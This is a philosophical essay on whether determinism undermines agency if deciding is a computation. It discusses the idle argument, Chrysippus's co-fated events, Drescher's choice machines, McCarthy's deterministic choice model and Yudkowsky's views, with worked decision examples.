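# Does determinism undermine agency if deciding is a computation the brain performs?

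## What determinism is and what it is said to threaten

Determinism is the thesis that the complete past together with the laws of nature fixes everything that happens later. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people could act freely in such a world, and even a small decision raises the question. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two boxes of cereal, one cheaper and the other with less sugar. She compares the prices, remembers what her dentist told her, decides that the price difference is too small to matter, and reaches for the box with less sugar. This account of her reasoning includes the considerations she had in view, the weight she gave them and the conclusion she drew, and most people would accept it as a good explanation of how the box got into her basket.

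The same few seconds also have a physical description. Light from the boxes strikes her retinas, signals pass through her brain, and muscles in her arm contract. This description doesn't include prices or dentists. In *Physics and Free Will*, Ismael (2014), a philosopher of physics, applies this kind of description to the whole universe. In Newton's mechanics, the positions and momenta of all the particles in the universe at one moment, plus the laws of motion, fix their positions and momenta at every later moment. Ismael points out that these particles include the ones in a person's hands, so in principle someone could calculate this morning's breakfast decision, and tomorrow's, from the state of the universe a billion years ago.

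Put like that, the two descriptions seem to compete. If the particles were already on course to bring that hand to that box, weighing sugar against price seems to have made no difference. Ismael traces the clash to two mental pictures, each of which works well enough on its own. When people make up their minds, they picture the self as standing outside the chain of physical causes and reaching in to move the body. When they think about physics, they picture a world with no outside to reach in from. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly suggests that people imagine "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future. He replies in *Thou Art Physics* (2008) that the physics that settles what people do includes their weighing of options. How well that reply works depends on what determinism is, and people often mistake it for something else.

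### Determinism, fatalism and predictability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism requires that the world have a definite state at each moment and that laws of nature hold everywhere and always. A full description of the world's state at one moment, together with the laws, must logically entail every later state. The entry also explains why the state must be that of the whole world. Suppose a woman stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not settle that she would, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system.

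Keil (2008), in *Determinism*, gives a definition that compares entire possible histories. A world W is deterministic if any possible world W′ that obeys the same laws and matches W at one time matches it at all times. If two such worlds match down to the last particle on Monday, a shopper in one cannot buy a different cereal on Tuesday from her counterpart in the other. Under this definition, and in most deterministic physical theories, the present state fixes the past as firmly as it fixes the future. "Fixes" therefore should not be read as "causes", since today's shopping did not cause the early universe. Keil adds that laws are abstract and make nothing happen. Where one thing causes another, the cause is an earlier event or state.

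Fatalism is the claim that an outcome will come about whatever anyone decides or does. If the shopper is fated to eat the sugary cereal, she will eat it even if she buys the other one, perhaps because the cashier swaps the boxes. The guarantee usually comes from a god or a prophecy, and determinism provides no such guarantee. In a deterministic world, the outcome comes about because of what led up to it, including her decision. One can still say, loosely, that whatever will happen in such a world is already destined to happen, but this wording makes it easy to confuse "destined, given everything that leads up to it" with "destined, whatever leads up to it". The idle argument, an ancient case for not bothering to act, infers fatalism from the premise that the future is fixed.

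Determinism is also easy to confuse with predictability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged the confusion in 1814, when he illustrated determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Keil distinguishes determinism, which concerns what is the case, from predictability, which concerns what someone can know. Either can occur without the other. A ball on a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle obeys deterministic laws, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies tiny differences in its starting direction, so no one with ordinary measuring instruments could predict its path for long. Conversely, the shopper's husband may guess her cereal correctly every week in a world whose laws leave room for chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism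 compares the fear of determinism to the fear of being a marionette. People who have this fear are alarmed at being controlled, whether or not anyone can predict their movements.

Determinism also does not imply that reasons have no effect on what people do. Philosophers use the term "bypassing" for the case in which people would act as they do regardless of what they think, want or decide. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on free will says that people want the link between their reasons and their decisions to be highly reliable, and that deterministic machinery in the brain might even be what makes it so.

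An example from the Stanford entry shows why determinism can still seem to bypass a person's reasons. Ted goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. If we explain this by the nearby causes (the game is on, he is a bit thirsty, he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this), he seems to have good reasons for getting a beer. If we explain it by the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, he looks like a puppet. Yet both explanations can be true of the same deterministic history. The second remains troubling because Ted had no say in how things stood in 1900. But that is a worry about where his reasons came from, and they still caused him to go to the fridge.

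Physics may not be deterministic. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and Pereboom, in *Free Will*, treats the choice between them as open. The question about agency remains even if physics is indeterministic, because a choice that depended on a random event in the brain would not obviously be any more the agent's own.

### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

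This debate is difficult partly because "free will" has several meanings. Pereboom distinguishes the ability to act or refrain, the ability to act without causes beyond one's control determining the act, the ability to respond to reasons, and the control that moral responsibility requires. Hardly anyone denies that people can respond to reasons, and defining free will as freedom from determination would settle the argument in one side's favor from the start. The remaining dispute is over whether people could have refrained and whether they have the control that moral responsibility requires.

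Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political movement) hold that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism, so they conclude that determinism is false. Free will sceptics hold that people lack the free will needed for basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise just for how one acted, apart from any good it would do.

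Pereboom illustrates basic desert with a case adapted from Immanuel Kant. A man on an isolated island murders everyone else there, and he is too full of hatred ever to reform. Punishing him would not deter, improve or protect anyone. Many people still feel that he deserves to suffer for what he did, and this is a feeling about basic desert. Sceptics think the feeling is mistaken. Most of them no longer argue from the truth of determinism, as earlier "hard determinists" did. They think people probably or certainly lack the free will that basic desert requires, whether or not determinism is true. They can still accept blame that aims to reform a wrongdoer or mend a relationship.

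### Computation and levels of description

Many cognitive scientists describe deciding as a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* roughly defines an algorithm as an explicit step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem, such as long division. A computation is the physical process of carrying out such a procedure from input to result, as a calculator or a schoolchild with a pencil does. Philosophers find it surprisingly hard to say why calculators compute but rocks do not, as the same encyclopedia's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains.

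Suppose someone enters seven plus five into a calculator and it displays twelve. An engineer could explain the result by tracing voltages through the chip, while anyone else would say that the machine added seven and five. Both accounts are correct, and it would be odd to ask whether the voltages or the addition produced the answer first, because the accounts describe the same event at two levels of description, one of which leaves out detail that the other includes. A calculator is about as close to deterministic as a machine can be, yet what it displays still depends on the sum entered.

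The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision, proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be understood at three levels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on levels of analysis happens to apply them to buying cereal:

- **Function:** the shopper selects from a set of options in the light of their costs and benefits.
- **Procedure:** some process generates the options, evaluates them and produces a decision. She might estimate the value of each box and compare the estimates, follow a rule of thumb, or imagine a few outcomes and average them.
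- **Hardware:** circuits of neurons turn what she sees into a movement.

Several procedures can serve the same function, and the same procedure could run in neurons or in silicon.

Higher-level descriptions can make clear what is hard to see in a physical one. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List imagines asking one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, another driver to go to King's Cross. Each takes him where he asked. A physicist would struggle to say what the two journeys had in common, since the brains, cars and routes all differed. A psychologist could simply say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there. This does not prove that the drivers' intentions caused anything. Some philosophers accept that both descriptions are true but insist that only the physical one identifies a real cause.

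People disagree about how literally to take the word "computation". The idea that the mind is a computing system has been very productive in cognitive science but remains contentious. Keil defines a deterministic automaton as one whose starting state, input and program completely determine its output. He notes that a brain could meet that definition only if nothing outside could disturb it once it had begun processing. Many outside events can disturb a brain, and some can suddenly kill the person. So the brain is strictly deterministic only if the world around it is too. For the argument about agency, it is enough that deciding is a physical process with steps, and that what the person does depends on how those steps go.

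### The central argument

Deliberation is an active mental process that aims to settle which of several incompatible actions to take. The argument that determinism leaves it in working order is short:

1. Deliberation is a physical process in the brain.
2. That process produces the action.
3. So, if determinism is true, it works through deliberation and not around it: the past and the laws fix what a person does by way of the deliberating that produces it.

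The first premise is about what deliberation is made of, and it is independent of determinism. As Keil observes, mental life could be wholly physical even if the laws left some things to chance. People who believe in an immaterial soul will reject the premise, but Ismael doubts that a soul would help them with determinism, since the body is physical and the laws would still determine how it moves.

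The argument depends more on the second premise. List rightly treats the suspicion that intentions are mere by-products of brain activity as a challenge to free will separate from determinism. If conscious deliberation were only a by-product of the real causes of action, it would be one in an indeterministic world too. The premise therefore needs its own evidence from neuroscience and the theory of causation.

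Given both premises, the conclusion follows easily. When the first domino in a row fixes the fall of the last, it does so by way of the dominoes in between, and removing one of them would stop the run. The comparison also shows how little has been established so far. A domino in the middle of the row makes a difference to what happens at the end, and no one would praise it or say that it could have stayed upright. Anyone who wants to defend human agency by this route has to say which of the following claims the argument is supposed to support:

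1. Deliberation is not idle.
2. A person who believes in determinism can deliberate rationally.
3. The agent could have done otherwise.
4. The agent is the source of the action in the sense that blame requires.

Deliberation is not idle if it affects what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* classes this as a matter of effective agency, the ability to act as one wishes in order to get what one wants, and notes that Greek and Roman philosophers discussed it alongside the question of who deserves praise or punishment. Whether a determinist can deliberate rationally is a separate question, about whether her deliberating is consistent with her beliefs. The shopper's weighing might be fully effective, but if she believed that one of the boxes was already ruled out, it might be incoherent for her to treat both as open to her.

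The remaining two claims correspond to the two threats set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004). One picture of freedom is a garden of forking paths, in which an agent has one past and several possible futures. Determinism allows only one future for a given past and set of laws, and the consequence argument concludes from this that if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise. The other picture starts from the difference between what a person does, such as picking up a cup of coffee, and what merely happens in her, such as the beating of her heart. Determinism seems to blur this difference, because conditions sufficient for her picking up the cup were in place before she was born. The two threats are separate. Some compatibilists give up the power to do otherwise and maintain that people are responsible without it, while some incompatibilists say that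 an agent with several possible futures would still not be free unless her action ultimately began with her.

Philosophers who accept the central argument disagree widely about how much of the list it covers. Yudkowsky applies it to choice, control and moral responsibility, which he says all need at least some determinism because nobody could plan or carry out anything amid chaos. A free will sceptic can accept the whole argument, agree that the shopper's thoughts about sugar caused her to put the box in her basket, and still deny that anyone has ever deserved blame in the basic sense.

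## The idle argument and why it fails

The idle argument is an ancient attempt to show that a fixed future makes effort pointless. Its standard example is a sick man who is wondering whether to call a doctor. Cicero, in *On Fate*, written in the months after Julius Caesar's murder in 44 BCE, sets it out as a dilemma:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
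2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero explains that philosophers named it the idle argument because anyone who followed it would live a life of complete inaction. By the same reasoning, a student could conclude that there is no point in revising for an exam, and a driver that there is no point in braking. Cicero also points out that the argument does not need fate, because replacing "it is fated that you will recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" leads to the same conclusion. The argument therefore concerns anyone who thinks there is already a fact about how the illness will end, including determinists.

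If "fated" means "determined", a determinist has to accept premise 3. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the mistake must lie in premises 1 and 2. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus’ Reply to the Idle Argument?*, explains what "whether or not you call" adds to each. In premise 1, the phrase means that the man would recover even without a doctor, so a doctor is not necessary. In premise 2, it means that he would fail to recover even with one, so a doctor is not sufficient. These are claims about medicine, and they don't follow from the fact that he will recover or that he won't. Suppose he will call a doctor, and the treatment will cure him. Then it is false that he would recover even if he didn't call, although it is true, and perhaps always was, that he will recover.

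The step is easy to miss because premise 1 is trivially true on a weak reading, in which the man will recover and will either call the doctor or not. But that gives him no reason not to call. The conclusion requires the strong reading, in which he would recover even without help, and nothing in the argument supports that reading.

In *Against Celsus*, the third-century Christian theologian Origen shows the mistake with a parody. If it is fated that you will have children, you will have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. If it is fated that you won't, you won't have them whether or not you sleep with a woman. So there is no point in sleeping with a woman. This argument has the same form as the original, but no one would accept its first premise.

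Some ancient philosophers thought they had to give up much more to escape this kind of reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle, on the most common interpretation, denied that statements about what may or may not happen are already true or false. Epicurus denied it too and, to keep the future open, also supposed that atoms occasionally swerve without a cause. They may have had other reasons for these views, but the idle argument fails even if every statement about the future is already true or false and every event has a cause.

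### Co-fated events

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BCE, could not answer the argument by denying fate. The Stoics believed that an unbroken series of causes, which they called fate, fixes everything that happens. Cicero reports that Chrysippus replied by dividing fated events into simple and complex ones. A simple event will happen whatever the person does. A complex event is fated together with other events it requires, and scholars usually translate his word for these as "co-fated". If Laius, a king in Greek legend, is fated to have a son called Oedipus, no one can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because his sleeping with a woman is part of what is fated. If the wrestler Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will have an opponent. In the same way, Chrysippus says, calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering.

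The doctor is a harder case than the other two because many people recover without a doctor, whereas nobody can wrestle without an opponent. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, infers that Chrysippus must have meant more broadly that an event is co-fated with whatever causes it needs in the particular case, even if a similar event could come about differently in another.

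More of his examples survive in a hostile account by the Epicurean Diogenianus, which the bishop Eusebius copied into one of his own books. The website Early Christian Writings reproduces it in English. If a cloak is fated not to get lost, its owner is also fated to look after it. If a man is fated to escape his enemies, he is also fated to run away from them. In the best example, someone says that a boxer named Hegesarchus will come out of a fight without a scratch. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to conclude that he can fight with his hands down, because the speaker based the prediction on how well Hegesarchus guards himself.

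The reply depends on the Stoic view that fate works through the events leading to an outcome, as the first domino in a row works through the others. The man's call has causes, and it is also one of the causes of his recovery. The idle argument, as Hildebrandt puts it, instead treats fate as a series of milestones in a person's life. If the recovery were a milestone, fixed in advance and on its own, what happened on the way to it would hardly matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can still be true of someone whom earlier causes have determined to seek treatment and live. Similarly, it can be true that a bridge would fall without its bolts, although nobody is going to remove them.

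The Academic sceptic Carneades did not think much of the idle argument, but he was not satisfied with co-fated events either. According to Cicero, he preferred to argue that if everything has antecedent causes, all events belong to one closely woven web and happen by necessity, so nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Unlike a defender of the idle argument, Carneades could agree that calling the doctor cures the patient and still deny that, in a deterministic world, the patient has any power over whether he calls. Chrysippus's point about the doctor was not meant to answer this objection and does not do so.

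### The error in numbers

Putting some made-up values on the doctor example shows how attractive the mistake is. Say that recovery is worth 100 to the patient and that calling the doctor costs him 5 in money and trouble. There are four ways things could go:

| | He recovers | He does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **He calls** | 95 | −5 |
| **He does not call** | 100 | 0 |

The patient might reason, "Either I will recover or I won't. In both cases I will be 5 better off if I haven't called, so I shouldn't call." Both comparisons are correct, but he has left out that calling affects whether he recovers.

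Suppose his chance of recovery is 0.9 with a doctor and 0.3 without. Calling is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, and not calling is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so he should call. He should call whenever doing so raises his chance of recovery by more than 5 percentage points.

There is nothing wrong with "in either case" reasoning when the cases do not depend on the act. Imagine a gambler who will win 100 if a coin lands heads, and who can buy a lucky charm for 5 before the toss. His table has exactly the same numbers in it. If the coin lands heads he is 5 better off without the charm, and if it lands tails he is 5 better off without it, so he should keep his money. Here the reasoning is sound, because the charm does nothing to the coin. If the chance of heads is *p*, buying the charm is worth 100*p* − 5 and not buying it is worth 100*p*, whatever *p* may be. The sick man has treated the doctor as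 a lucky charm. (Matters are more contentious when the cases are linked to the act in some way other than the act's causing them, as in Newcomb's problem.)

Even if determinism is true and the patient's recovery is already settled, the chances can describe what he knows. Suppose there are a hundred patients who, as far as anyone can tell, are in the same condition as he is, and that the doctor never makes anyone worse. Thirty would recover with or without her, ten would not recover in either case, and sixty would recover only if they called her. That gives ninety recoveries if they all call and thirty if none of them do. This is compatible with determinism, because the state of each patient's body could completely settle which group he belongs to.

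For forty of these patients, then, the call makes no difference. Hildebrandt reports an objection based on such cases by Brennan, a scholar of Stoicism. A person cannot know which of his actions are co-fated with the outcome he wants. If a child is drowning, perhaps she will die unless he goes in after her, but perhaps someone else will save her, or she will catch hold of a log and get to shore. Brennan argues that since the outcome is already set, the person cannot make it more likely, so it is rational for him to be lazy.

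The first half of this is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Each patient's outcome is set, and for sixty of the hundred, whether they call the doctor is part of what sets it. A patient who cannot tell which group he is in gives up 5 by calling and gets a 60 percent chance that the call will save him. That chance is worth 60 to him, so he comes out 55 ahead, the same margin as before. Not knowing whether an action is needed is an ordinary reason to take precautions, and it is just as good a reason if determinism is true.

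### If the calling is fated too

A more stubborn patient might agree that he will recover only if he calls the doctor, but reply that, according to Chrysippus, the call is fated too. Since he either will call or won't, he might ask why he should bother deciding.

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote his own *On Fate* against the determinists, made an objection of this kind. In the passage Hildebrandt quotes, Alexander argues that if causes laid down beforehand produce everything we do, we gain nothing by deliberating, because afterwards we must do "what we would have done if we had not deliberated". He also predicts that people who believed in determinism would give up anything that took effort and choose whatever was easy and pleasant.

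Alexander's words show the mistake. Even if a person will call the doctor after thinking it over, it does not follow that he would have called without thinking it over. The original argument makes the same mistake about calling the doctor and recovering. O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, gives the example of someone who has received a job offer. Weighing the offer is itself something she does, and it will probably lead to a better decision than flipping a coin would. Even if she is fated to accept, she isn't fated to accept regardless of whether she thinks about it.

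The stubborn patient therefore cannot leave the matter to fate by waiting, because if he waits, he was fated to wait. Unless someone else steps in, the doctor will come only if he decides to call her, so his decision is as necessary as the call. Co-fating answers the claim that deliberation has no effect just as well as it answers the same claim about calling the doctor.

Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, argues that the idle argument's main challenge concerns motivation. Someone who believes that his future is inevitable wants to know why he should make an effort, and Chrysippus tells him only that the effort is co-fated with the result. Soto finds this reply circular and disappointing, although he agrees that the idle argument fails as an objection to Stoic determinism. He also discusses scholars who are more sympathetic to the reply. Boeri and Salles doubt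 that it will fully persuade anyone who already thinks that real agency requires actions that might not have happened, but they think it undermines the claim that effort is senseless if fatalism is true. Bobzien thinks it was enough for Chrysippus that the action was in the agent's control and, plausibly, necessary for the result.

Soto is right that telling a patient his effort is fated does not encourage him to make it. But Chrysippus may not have needed to encourage anyone. Before the patient heard the idle argument, he already had a reason to call a doctor: he wanted to get well, and calling would help. The argument was supposed to remove that reason by showing that calling would not help, and because it fails, he still has the reason. He may still feel that something is wrong with trying to settle a question he believes is already settled. That difficulty is about whether his beliefs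 are consistent, and it would remain even if he had no doubt that his decision would work.

Diogenianus raised a different objection. He says that if fate produced even my wish to look after my cloak, I deserve no blame when it is lost and no praise when it is safe. Ferreira argues from this passage that Chrysippus was answering a separate objection there, about praise and blame, which do not come up in Cicero's and Origen's reports of the idle argument. This objection is more serious, and the doctor example doesn't answer it, because an action can be effective without being to anyone's credit. Diogenianus also says that what depends on us is the opposite of what is fated, as sweet is of bitter, but he builds this into his definition of fated events as those that happen whether we want them to or not. A determinist can agree that a recovery that depends on calling the doctor isn't fated in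 that sense.

Alexander had one more version, which Hildebrandt considers his best. It compares the risks of being wrong about determinism, without claiming that determinism is false. If determinism is true and people disbelieve it, Alexander says, their error is only one of words, because they will do what they were always going to do. If it is false and people believe it, they may become lazy and fail to do many things they ought to do. Since we can't be sure whether it is true, he concludes, it is safer not to believe it. Hildebrandt thinks this version escapes Chrysippus's reply because it needs to show only that ordinary people who accept determinism could have good reasons to slacken, which doesn't require refuting Chrysippus.

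This is a reason to avoid a belief, not evidence against it, and its strength depends on what people would actually do. Hildebrandt doubts that many people would conclude that their actions don't matter, though some surveys suggest that this confusion is common. She does think they might reasonably worry about whether they are the ultimate source of their actions. She also points out that believing in determinism could make people lazy even if determinism is true, and that it would then have been better if they had not believed it. That seems correct, but it is awkward for Alexander because it means that people's beliefs affect what they do and how things turn out even in a deterministic world, which is roughly what Chrysippus had argued.

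### Local fatalism

Sometimes the idle argument's premises are true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such situations "local fatalism," meaning that in a particular case the outcome will be the same whatever the person decides. O'Keefe retells the idle argument with a snakebite victim who is deciding whether to rush to the hospital. If the venom will kill her within an hour and the nearest antivenom is three hours away, she will die whether or not she sets out. Deliberating about the trip cannot help her survive, though she can still usefully decide other things, such as whom to telephone.

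Chrysippus allowed for something like this with his simple events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that a mortal will die at some time or other, whatever he does. Cicero gives a stranger example, in which Chrysippus says that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. Scholars disagree about how to read it, as Ferreira describes. Sedley connects it with a dream in which Socrates, in prison, learned that he would die on the third day, and suggests that every route open to him led to the same date. If he had escaped, for instance, the authorities might have recaptured him in time. Bobzien objects that this would let the idle argument back in, because if some deaths are fixed in that way and nobody can tell which, a sick man can always say that his own may be one of them.

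The Stoics also compared a human being to a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog can trot along willingly or be dragged, but it ends up in the same place. Taken literally, this would make all of life a case of local fatalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Chrysippus probably did not mean it literally, because that would make deliberation futile, and he insisted that deliberation was not futile. The comparison may just mean that people who try to defy fate make themselves miserable, and that their defiance was itself fated.

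The snakebite victim will die whatever she decides, because the antivenom is three hours away and the venom will kill her sooner. Determinism does not imply that decisions in general make no difference, since a determined outcome can result from a decision and would have been different without it. Local fatalism does not require determinism either. Even if the victim's choice depended on a random event in her brain, she would still be too far from the antivenom to survive.

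One therefore has to examine a situation to find out whether it is of this kind. Bobzien's sick man is right that his illness might be one that no doctor can affect, as was true for forty of the hundred patients in the example. But if he values recovery at 100 and avoiding the call at 5, he should still call the doctor unless he has evidence that calling would save fewer than five in a hundred patients like him, and the truth of determinism is not evidence of that.

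## How a deterministic system can choose

The sick man has to compare two courses of action to work out that he should call the doctor, and then act on the comparison. A machine can do the same, and its workings are easier to inspect than a brain's. The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls a mechanism that selects an action by comparing the expected results of several a "choice machine". Drescher (2009) argues in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* that people are choice machines and that such machines can work perfectly well in a deterministic universe.

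Suppose a traveller has to cross a town, and a small program on her phone picks the means of transport. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the options, which are walking, the bus and a taxi.
2. It predicts the result of each. Walking takes 40 minutes and is free, the bus takes 20 minutes and costs 2, and a taxi takes 10 minutes and costs 12.
3. It scores the results by multiplying the minutes by the value the traveller puts on a minute of her time, and adding the fare.
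4. It picks the option with the lowest total.

| | Total at 0.20 a minute | Total at 1.50 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| **Walk** | 8 | 60 |
| **Bus** | 6 | 32 |
| **Taxi** | 14 | 27 |

If she enters 0.20 on a free afternoon, the program picks the bus. If she is late for a job interview and enters 1.50, it picks the taxi. It picks walking at any value below 0.10 and the taxi at any value above 1.00.

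Given these fares, these times and a value of 0.20, the program can pick only the bus, however often she runs it. Its choice still depends on the evaluation. If roadworks stretched the bus ride to 40 minutes, the bus would cost 10 and the program would pick walking. If a programmer deleted the third step, the program would have nothing to rank. Picking at random would cost the traveller 9.33 on average at the lower value, compared with 6 for the bus. According to Drescher, this kind of advantage is why a designer would build agents that choose, and why evolution might produce them.

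Drescher argues that a program can really choose even if the outcome was settled before it started. In a passage quoted in Clark's *Good and Real*, a review of Drescher's 2006 book of the same name, he compares denying this to saying that a motor didn't really exert any force because it was already settled how far it would turn. Choosing and turning are both processes, and a process can take place even if its outcome is settled. This answers the objection that nothing happened, but it doesn't show that what happened includes everything people mean by a choice.

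### McCarthy's two stages

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, expressed the mechanism in logic. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides it into two stages. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second selects the action with the preferred consequences and carries it out. He uses the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change situations. In this language, Result(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that would follow if the agent did action *a* in situation *s*. With only two actions to choose between, the theory comes down to two statements, slightly simplified here:

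- Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) is *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.
- In situation *s*, the agent does Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*).

In McCarthy's example, a man called greedy John has two possible actions. The first would leave him with two million dollars and the second with one million, and he prefers any situation in which he is richer. It follows logically that he will do the first.

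The first stage alone is a nondeterministic theory, because it gives a result for each action but doesn't specify which action will occur. Once McCarthy adds the rule for choosing, only one future is possible. A deterministic process can therefore contain a theory in which several futures are open. McCarthy suggests that the sensation of free will comes from the first stage, because people can observe themselves when they have identified their options but not yet picked one. This is plausible, though he offers no experiment to support it.

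Such a theory describes results only roughly. The traveller's program represents the bus ride as 20 minutes and a fare of 2, and leaves out the weather and the other passengers. McCarthy considers deciding what to include part of the problem of building a machine with human-level intelligence.

Many systems act without comparing consequences. McCarthy credits Drescher with an earlier contrast between systems that predict and value results and systems that use "situation-action" rules, which go straight from the features of a situation to an action. An example of such a rule is "take a taxi if it is raining, and otherwise walk". These rules are often better, because comparing consequences is slow. McCarthy points out that the purpose of practice is often to replace comparison with an automatic response, as when a driver learns to brake. But if taxi fares triple, a traveller following the rule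 will keep taking taxis in the rain until somebody rewrites it, while a program that compares consequences will change its answer as soon as it has the new fares.

### Options that will not be taken

At 0.20 a minute, most of the program's computation goes to journeys that will not happen. The program has to score walking and the taxi to determine that they lose, even though it can seem confused to treat them as possible if determinism is true and the traveller was never going to take either that afternoon. It could rule out walking in advance only if it had already calculated that walking's score of 8 is higher than the winning score of 6.

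Drescher imagines a simulated creature with some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left, so it moves right. It never moves left, because it has worked out what would happen if it did.

In another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky explains "could" in terms of this kind of search. A planning procedure marks the present situation as reachable, then marks whatever the available actions would lead to from there, and looks for the best of the marked outcomes. When the traveller thinks "I could take a taxi", she is marking the taxi ride as reachable, not claiming that the laws of physics leave two futures open.

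Such a mark can still be wrong. If the taxi drivers are on strike, the traveller can't take a taxi, even if her search procedure marked that option. McCarthy adds that people discard obviously bad options before they compare the rest, which would explain why someone says "I could do that, but I really can't". Whether the agent was able to take an option that passes all these tests, in the sense that matters for freedom, depends on what an ability is, and philosophers have given several conflicting accounts of that.

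This account has a gap. The procedure relies on claims about what would happen if the agent took an option that she will not in fact take. In a deterministic world, she could take that option only if the past or the laws had been different, so it is not obvious what such claims are about. Drescher calls the relation they describe "would be-if", and he admits that he has no complete theory of it. The traveller's program avoids the difficulty because it never considers the whole universe, but takes the timetable and fares as given and tries out one journey at a time. This works because the bus takes 20 minutes whatever brought her to the bus stop. The method is less reliable when another part of the situation, such as someone's prediction of her choice, depends on how she chooses.

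### "Me" and "physics"

People who accept this about a program may still resist it about themselves, because they picture "me" and "physics" as rival causes. In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky points out that a person is part of physics, so the two cannot compete.

He compares a person's relation to physics with a hand's relation to its fingers. Nobody wonders whether a hand picked up a cup or only the fingers, thumb and palm did, because anyone can see that the hand consists of them. A decision consists of atoms, but people can't see this as they can with a hand, because too many levels of organisation lie in between. This is why "your brain decided, you didn't" can sound like a discovery, whereas "your desires and plans determined what you did, you didn't" sounds silly.

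In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that the question was about free will, and that showing a person to be part of physics does not answer it. Another doubted the essay's diagnosis, arguing that people feel they make choices but don't feel they are outside physics, because they have no worthwhile intuitions about physics. Both objections have some force. The corrected picture removes only one reason for thinking that determinism excludes agency, so it won't persuade someone who has a different reason. It also doesn't settle whether the thoughts or the atoms should be called the cause, which is a separate argument about causal exclusion.

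*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* (Julius, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to an exercise by the author and podcaster Sam Harris. Harris asks listeners to think of a film and notice how titles come to mind. They know *The Wizard of Oz*, but it may not have occurred to them, and they had no control over whether it did. Harris concludes that people only witness their decisions.

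Julius tried the exercise and wrote down the steps, which included setting a goal, prompting memory for titles, imagining giving each answer, judging how good it would be, and committing to one. Julius agrees that the titles just pop up, but regards this as a limit on the options. For Julius, free will is the running of this procedure, and the procedure is the person, with no further "I" operating it. The weighing can affect the answer, which may change if someone says halfway through that everybody will laugh at *My Little Pony*.

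Several commenters replied that Harris would not deny any of this. One wrote that Harris and Julius agree about how the brain works and differ only over what to call "free will" and "choice". Julius conceded that there was little empirical difference, but argued for a vocabulary that distinguishes choosing orange juice from spilling it in a muscle spasm. The distinction is real because telling the drinker that the juice is poisoned will change the choice but will not stop the spasm. But anyone, including Harris, can draw it without using the words "free will".

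Julius then replied to the original post in *Contra Myself on Free Will*, which concedes more. He imagines showing a college freshman photographs of his future job, wife and house in Texas. The freshman would stop feeling that his life could go in a thousand directions, although his future would be no more determined than before. Julius infers that the feeling of openness depends on ignorance, which fits Yudkowsky's account of "could". A search marks several outcomes as reachable because it has not yet settled on one, and someone who already knew the outcome would have nothing left to search for.

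### Does control require determinism?

Yudkowsky goes further than most compatibilists. He holds that control requires determinism, or at least "some patches of determinism", and calls this view "requiredism". He argues that a plan has to bring about its result in some orderly way, so if the physical world did not determine what happens next, a person's plans could not determine it either.

Suppose a fault makes the fourth step of the traveller's program ignore the scores and pick at random. The evaluation then has no control over the journey, as Yudkowsky would expect. Now suppose the fourth step picks the journey with the lowest total 99 times in 100, and otherwise a truly random event makes it pick one of the other two with equal probability. At 0.20 a minute, the average cost is 0.99 × 6 + 0.005 × 8 + 0.005 × 14, or 6.05. That is only 0.05 more per trip, so the program is almost as useful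 as before, even though its choice was undetermined on every trip.

So control seems to need a reliable link between the evaluation and the action, and it weakens gradually as the link becomes less reliable. Determinism would make the link perfect, but it doesn't need to be. Yudkowsky describes the alternative to determinism as "utter chaos", but laws that fix only the probabilities of events are neither deterministic nor chaotic. In places he requires only order, or a lawful reality, in the parts of the world that a person controls. That weaker claim is right, but it isn't about determinism. Drescher more carefully says that the universe is deterministic enough for his purposes and that "a little randomness doesn't hurt".

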